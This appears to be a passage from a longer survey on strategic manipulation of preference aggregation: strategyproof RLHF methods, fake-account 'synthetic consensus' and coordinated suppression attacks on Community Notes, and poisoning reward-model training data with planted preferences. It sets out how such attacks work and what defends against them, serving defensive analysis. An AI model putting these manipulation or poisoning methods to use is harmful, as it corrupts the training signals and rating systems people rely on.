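*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a training method can remove raters' incentive to lie. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they like better by labeling dishonestly, whatever the other raters do.

Existing methods fail this test. Pessimistic Social Welfare, for example, picks the policy with the highest total reward. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Reply A has 0.5 units of each, while reply B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. A wins with a total reward of 1, against 0.75 for B. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises the first rater's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the lowest reward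 any rater gets, because the liar then appears to be the rater who gets the least from A.

A single liar can do much more damage than this. In the paper's worst case, everyone but the liar cares a little about one feature. A rival answer has almost nothing that anyone values, but it has a lot of a second feature that nobody cares about. The liar claims to want the second feature as much as all the others combined want the first. The rival answer wins, and the average reward falls almost to zero. A tighter cap on each rater's weight would reduce the damage, because the example requires one person to claim as much weight as everyone else combined.

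Completely removing the incentive to lie can also reduce total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and no voter can ever gain by lying, then one voter decides every result.

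As an example of the worst case, suppose ten raters each have a different favorite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but a strategyproof rule that follows one rater picks that rater's favorite, which is worth about 1 in total. The bound also holds for rules that use chance.

### The Pessimistic Median method

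Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that nearly removes the incentive under stronger assumptions. It has four steps:

1. Fit each rater's weights separately, using only that rater's comparisons.
2. Find the range of weights that could plausibly have produced those choices.
3. Take the median across raters for each feature, for every combination of weights within these ranges.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest score across all these medians is highest.

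The method assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the policy can adjust each feature independently. Each feature is then decided by a separate vote, in which only the sign of the median weight matters. The three replies in the 60/40 example violate the second assumption, because the blunt and warm replies are both less accurate than the plain one.

If raters could state their weights exactly, honesty would be their best strategy under these assumptions. Because the method has to estimate weights from comparisons, an error can change the sign of a median, which leaves a small incentive to lie. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the most a rater can gain is proportional to

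κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound.

The loss in average reward, compared with the best policy, is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of raters, so with ten times as many raters, each would have to supply a hundred times as many comparisons to keep it constant.

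The first term is supposed to disappear as raters are added, because the proof assumes that the median approaches the average. This is true of a symmetric population but not of a lopsided one. If 60% of people have a weight of 0.5 on bluntness and 40% have a weight of −1, the average is −0.1 and the median is 0.5, however many people take part. The method would then favor bluntness even though the average weight on it is negative.

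### Counting sides instead of strength

Another defense is to count only which of two answers each person prefers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that such rules are strategyproof when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features. Extra support for an answer can never make the model less likely to choose it, and raters don't count for more when they feel strongly, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. One such rule picks a rater at random for each question and answers as that person would. A single model can at least approximately reproduce this rule's average results, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each rater.

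Ordinary pooled training also becomes strategyproof if raters never hesitate and the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. In the proof, the model chooses between two answers with probabilities that reflect the vote. The guarantee doesn't cover the policy in the Borda example, which always gives the highest-scoring answer, or a policy that training has pushed to find the single best answer.

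These rules can also work badly. If a large majority has a weak preference and a small group has a strong opposing one, picking raters at random can lose almost all the achievable benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, including Community Alignment, because that pattern did not arise there. Some Community Alignment raters were still worse off than they would have been with random answers.

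A developer could guarantee everyone a minimum level of benefit. In the extreme version, the developer maximizes the lowest reward, and raters can manipulate this by appearing badly served.

Payments are another way to encourage honesty. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, design costs that depend on what raters report, so that honesty is their best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, consider raters' effort as well as their honesty, because careless labels also undermine training.

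### Faking agreement between opponents

None of these rules helps much if one person can pose as many. Twenty fake accounts can move both a median and an average. Community Notes makes this harder because it looks for agreement between people with different viewpoints, so accounts that always vote alike add little. But the system infers those viewpoints from the accounts' own ratings, so one person could make fake accounts appear to have different viewpoints by rating some notes differently from each.

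Selvam and colleagues studied whether a group could exploit the separation by having its accounts disagree about most notes and then agree on a chosen one. They call the result synthetic consensus. In a simulation using X's public data, 100 accounts ended up with viewpoint scores ranging from −0.4 to 0.4, although one group controlled them all.

The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would lift recent notes over the publication threshold of 0.40. The table shows the share of notes that would need fewer than ten.

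| Note's original score | Viewpoints limited to −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints limited to −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lowest half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (publication threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% for notes below the median is based on some accounts having more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts reached. With the viewpoints the simulated accounts did reach, the figure is 7.0%. The lowest-scoring notes were safe in both cases.

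### When "not helpful" raises the score

A "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose ten raters call a note helpful, five with a viewpoint of −0.4 and five at −0.6. Because they are all on one side, the model attributes part of their support to their viewpoint, and the note scores about 0.32. If someone at −1 then calls the note unhelpful, the score rises to about 0.50. Viewpoint no longer explains the support well, because a rater further out on the same side rated the note unhelpful, so the model attributes more of the support to the note itself.

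These figures use penalties of 0.15 on the note's score and 0.03 on its viewpoint, scaled by the number of ratings on the note. X scales its penalties differently, which makes the effect much smaller for a note with so few ratings. X also requires helpful ratings from both sides, so it still wouldn't publish this note.

### Defenses at X

The analysis covers only the core scoring model, without several of X's safeguards. The live system looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns and can recalculate scores without them. It also checks each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both measures make it harder to use the same accounts repeatedly. Requiring support from both sides helps less, because the fake accounts already appear to be on both sides.

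A published note also attracts new ratings, which could reverse a manipulated result. But an attacker might need fewer ratings than Selvam and colleagues calculated, because the researchers added ratings one at a time and did not search for the best combination.

X deployed another defense as part of this research. X calculates a second score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and doesn't display a note if its two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so if X asked 1% of eligible accounts about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at X, which allowed them to deploy the defense but also gives them an interest in its success.

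### Keeping helpful notes out

Manipulators can also suppress good notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were really helpful. Each main simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about 1.8 million ratings distributed as they are on X.

In the baseline simulations, the system failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes even when all the raters were honest. Sparse data may explain much of this, because the system missed only 1.3% of helpful notes when 2,000 raters each rated the same 2,000 notes.

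The researchers then added saboteurs who rated helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, every note the system published was unhelpful.

X has a filter that removes raters whose ratings match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. It removed most saboteurs when they were fairly rare. When they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed the final decisions, so their ratings matched those decisions and the filter stopped removing them.

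A coordinated group could instead suppress only notes that leaned to one side. This took about 20% of raters in the baseline case and barely affected other notes. When honest raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate according to their slant, a group of 5% to 19% of raters was enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

Selvam and colleagues consider a few ratings aimed at one note, while Truong and colleagues consider a campaign across the whole system. The dataset behind the simulations has about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be nearly 140,000 people. The simulated saboteurs also knew exactly which notes deserved publication, something real saboteurs could not know.

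In simulations by Truong and colleagues, coordinated suppression cut the share of targeted notes that the system published from about 20% to 1%. They suggest encouraging people to rate notes from all sides and watching for sudden drops in how many of one side's notes are published. Detecting such a drop requires an independent measure of each note's slant, because manipulation also distorts the system's own estimate.

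### Which results apply to reward models?

Some of the theory applies directly to reward models with learned user weights. The population direction in Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) is close to an average, so users can move it by exaggerating their preferences. They can also gain influence by submitting more comparisons. LoRe's constraint on users' weights limits exaggeration within a fixed basis, but it doesn't limit the influence of extra accounts.

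Replacing RBD's average with a median is harder than it sounds, because the result depends on the choice of features. Suppose three users weight accuracy and bluntness at (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, −1). Taking the median of each weight gives (1, 0). If we replace "accuracy" with "accuracy minus bluntness" and adjust the weights to keep every score the same, the median becomes (1, 2), which is (1, 1) in the original features. Bluntness now counts as much as accuracy, although no user's preferences have changed. A developer would have to settle on the features before anyone could know what the median protects.

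Reward models often learn their features and weights from the same comparisons, so a manipulator might influence both. The strategyproofness proofs do not cover this because they take the features as given. Park and colleagues study shared features with personal weights but treat strategic raters as a separate problem. An and Du say that resisting coalitions with realistic limits on size and information is an open problem.

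Synthetic consensus could also affect reward models that look for agreement between different kinds of user. These models infer a user's type from their choices, just as Community Notes infers viewpoints from ratings. But the figures of ten ratings and 12% of raters apply to Community Notes, and no comparable figures exist for RBD or LoRe.

Personalization might discourage some dishonesty. A real user who exaggerates a dislike of bluntness to influence everyone else would also train their own assistant to be gentler than they want. This would not deter hired raters or people using fake accounts, who don't have to use the resulting assistant.

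### Faking individual preferences

A manipulator could also target the personal part. Eldagla and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to poison a dataset so that it appears to contain individual preferences, and the resulting personalized system wouldn't serve its users faithfully. Such data might benefit a company selling personalization, or someone who wanted to move a shared value into the personal part. For example, if the labels made half the users appear to reject accuracy, accuracy would look like a matter of taste.

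RBD's tests suggest that such poisoning could work. The model recovered the artificial taste that the researchers planted in PRISM, so a test for real personal preferences could accept planted ones too. But the researchers changed the numbers representing the answers. An attacker would probably have to change the answers or labels, and nobody has tested how many changes that would take.

Existing work on poisoning doesn't settle how the separation can be manipulated. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees against attackers who adapt as a model learns, and warns that poisoned feedback could make a reward model favor particular demographic groups or political entities. But its reward-learning experiment uses a single linear model for everyone, with no separate part for individual preferences.

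Asking the same accounts to repeat their choices might not expose the poisoning, because a program can apply a fake preference consistently. Unusually high consistency could be a warning sign, since people in the earlier three-day test repeated only 68% of their choices. A developer could also use X's defense by recruiting a random sample of the original raters, asking them to judge new answers under supervision, and checking whether their supposed preferences still predict their choices.
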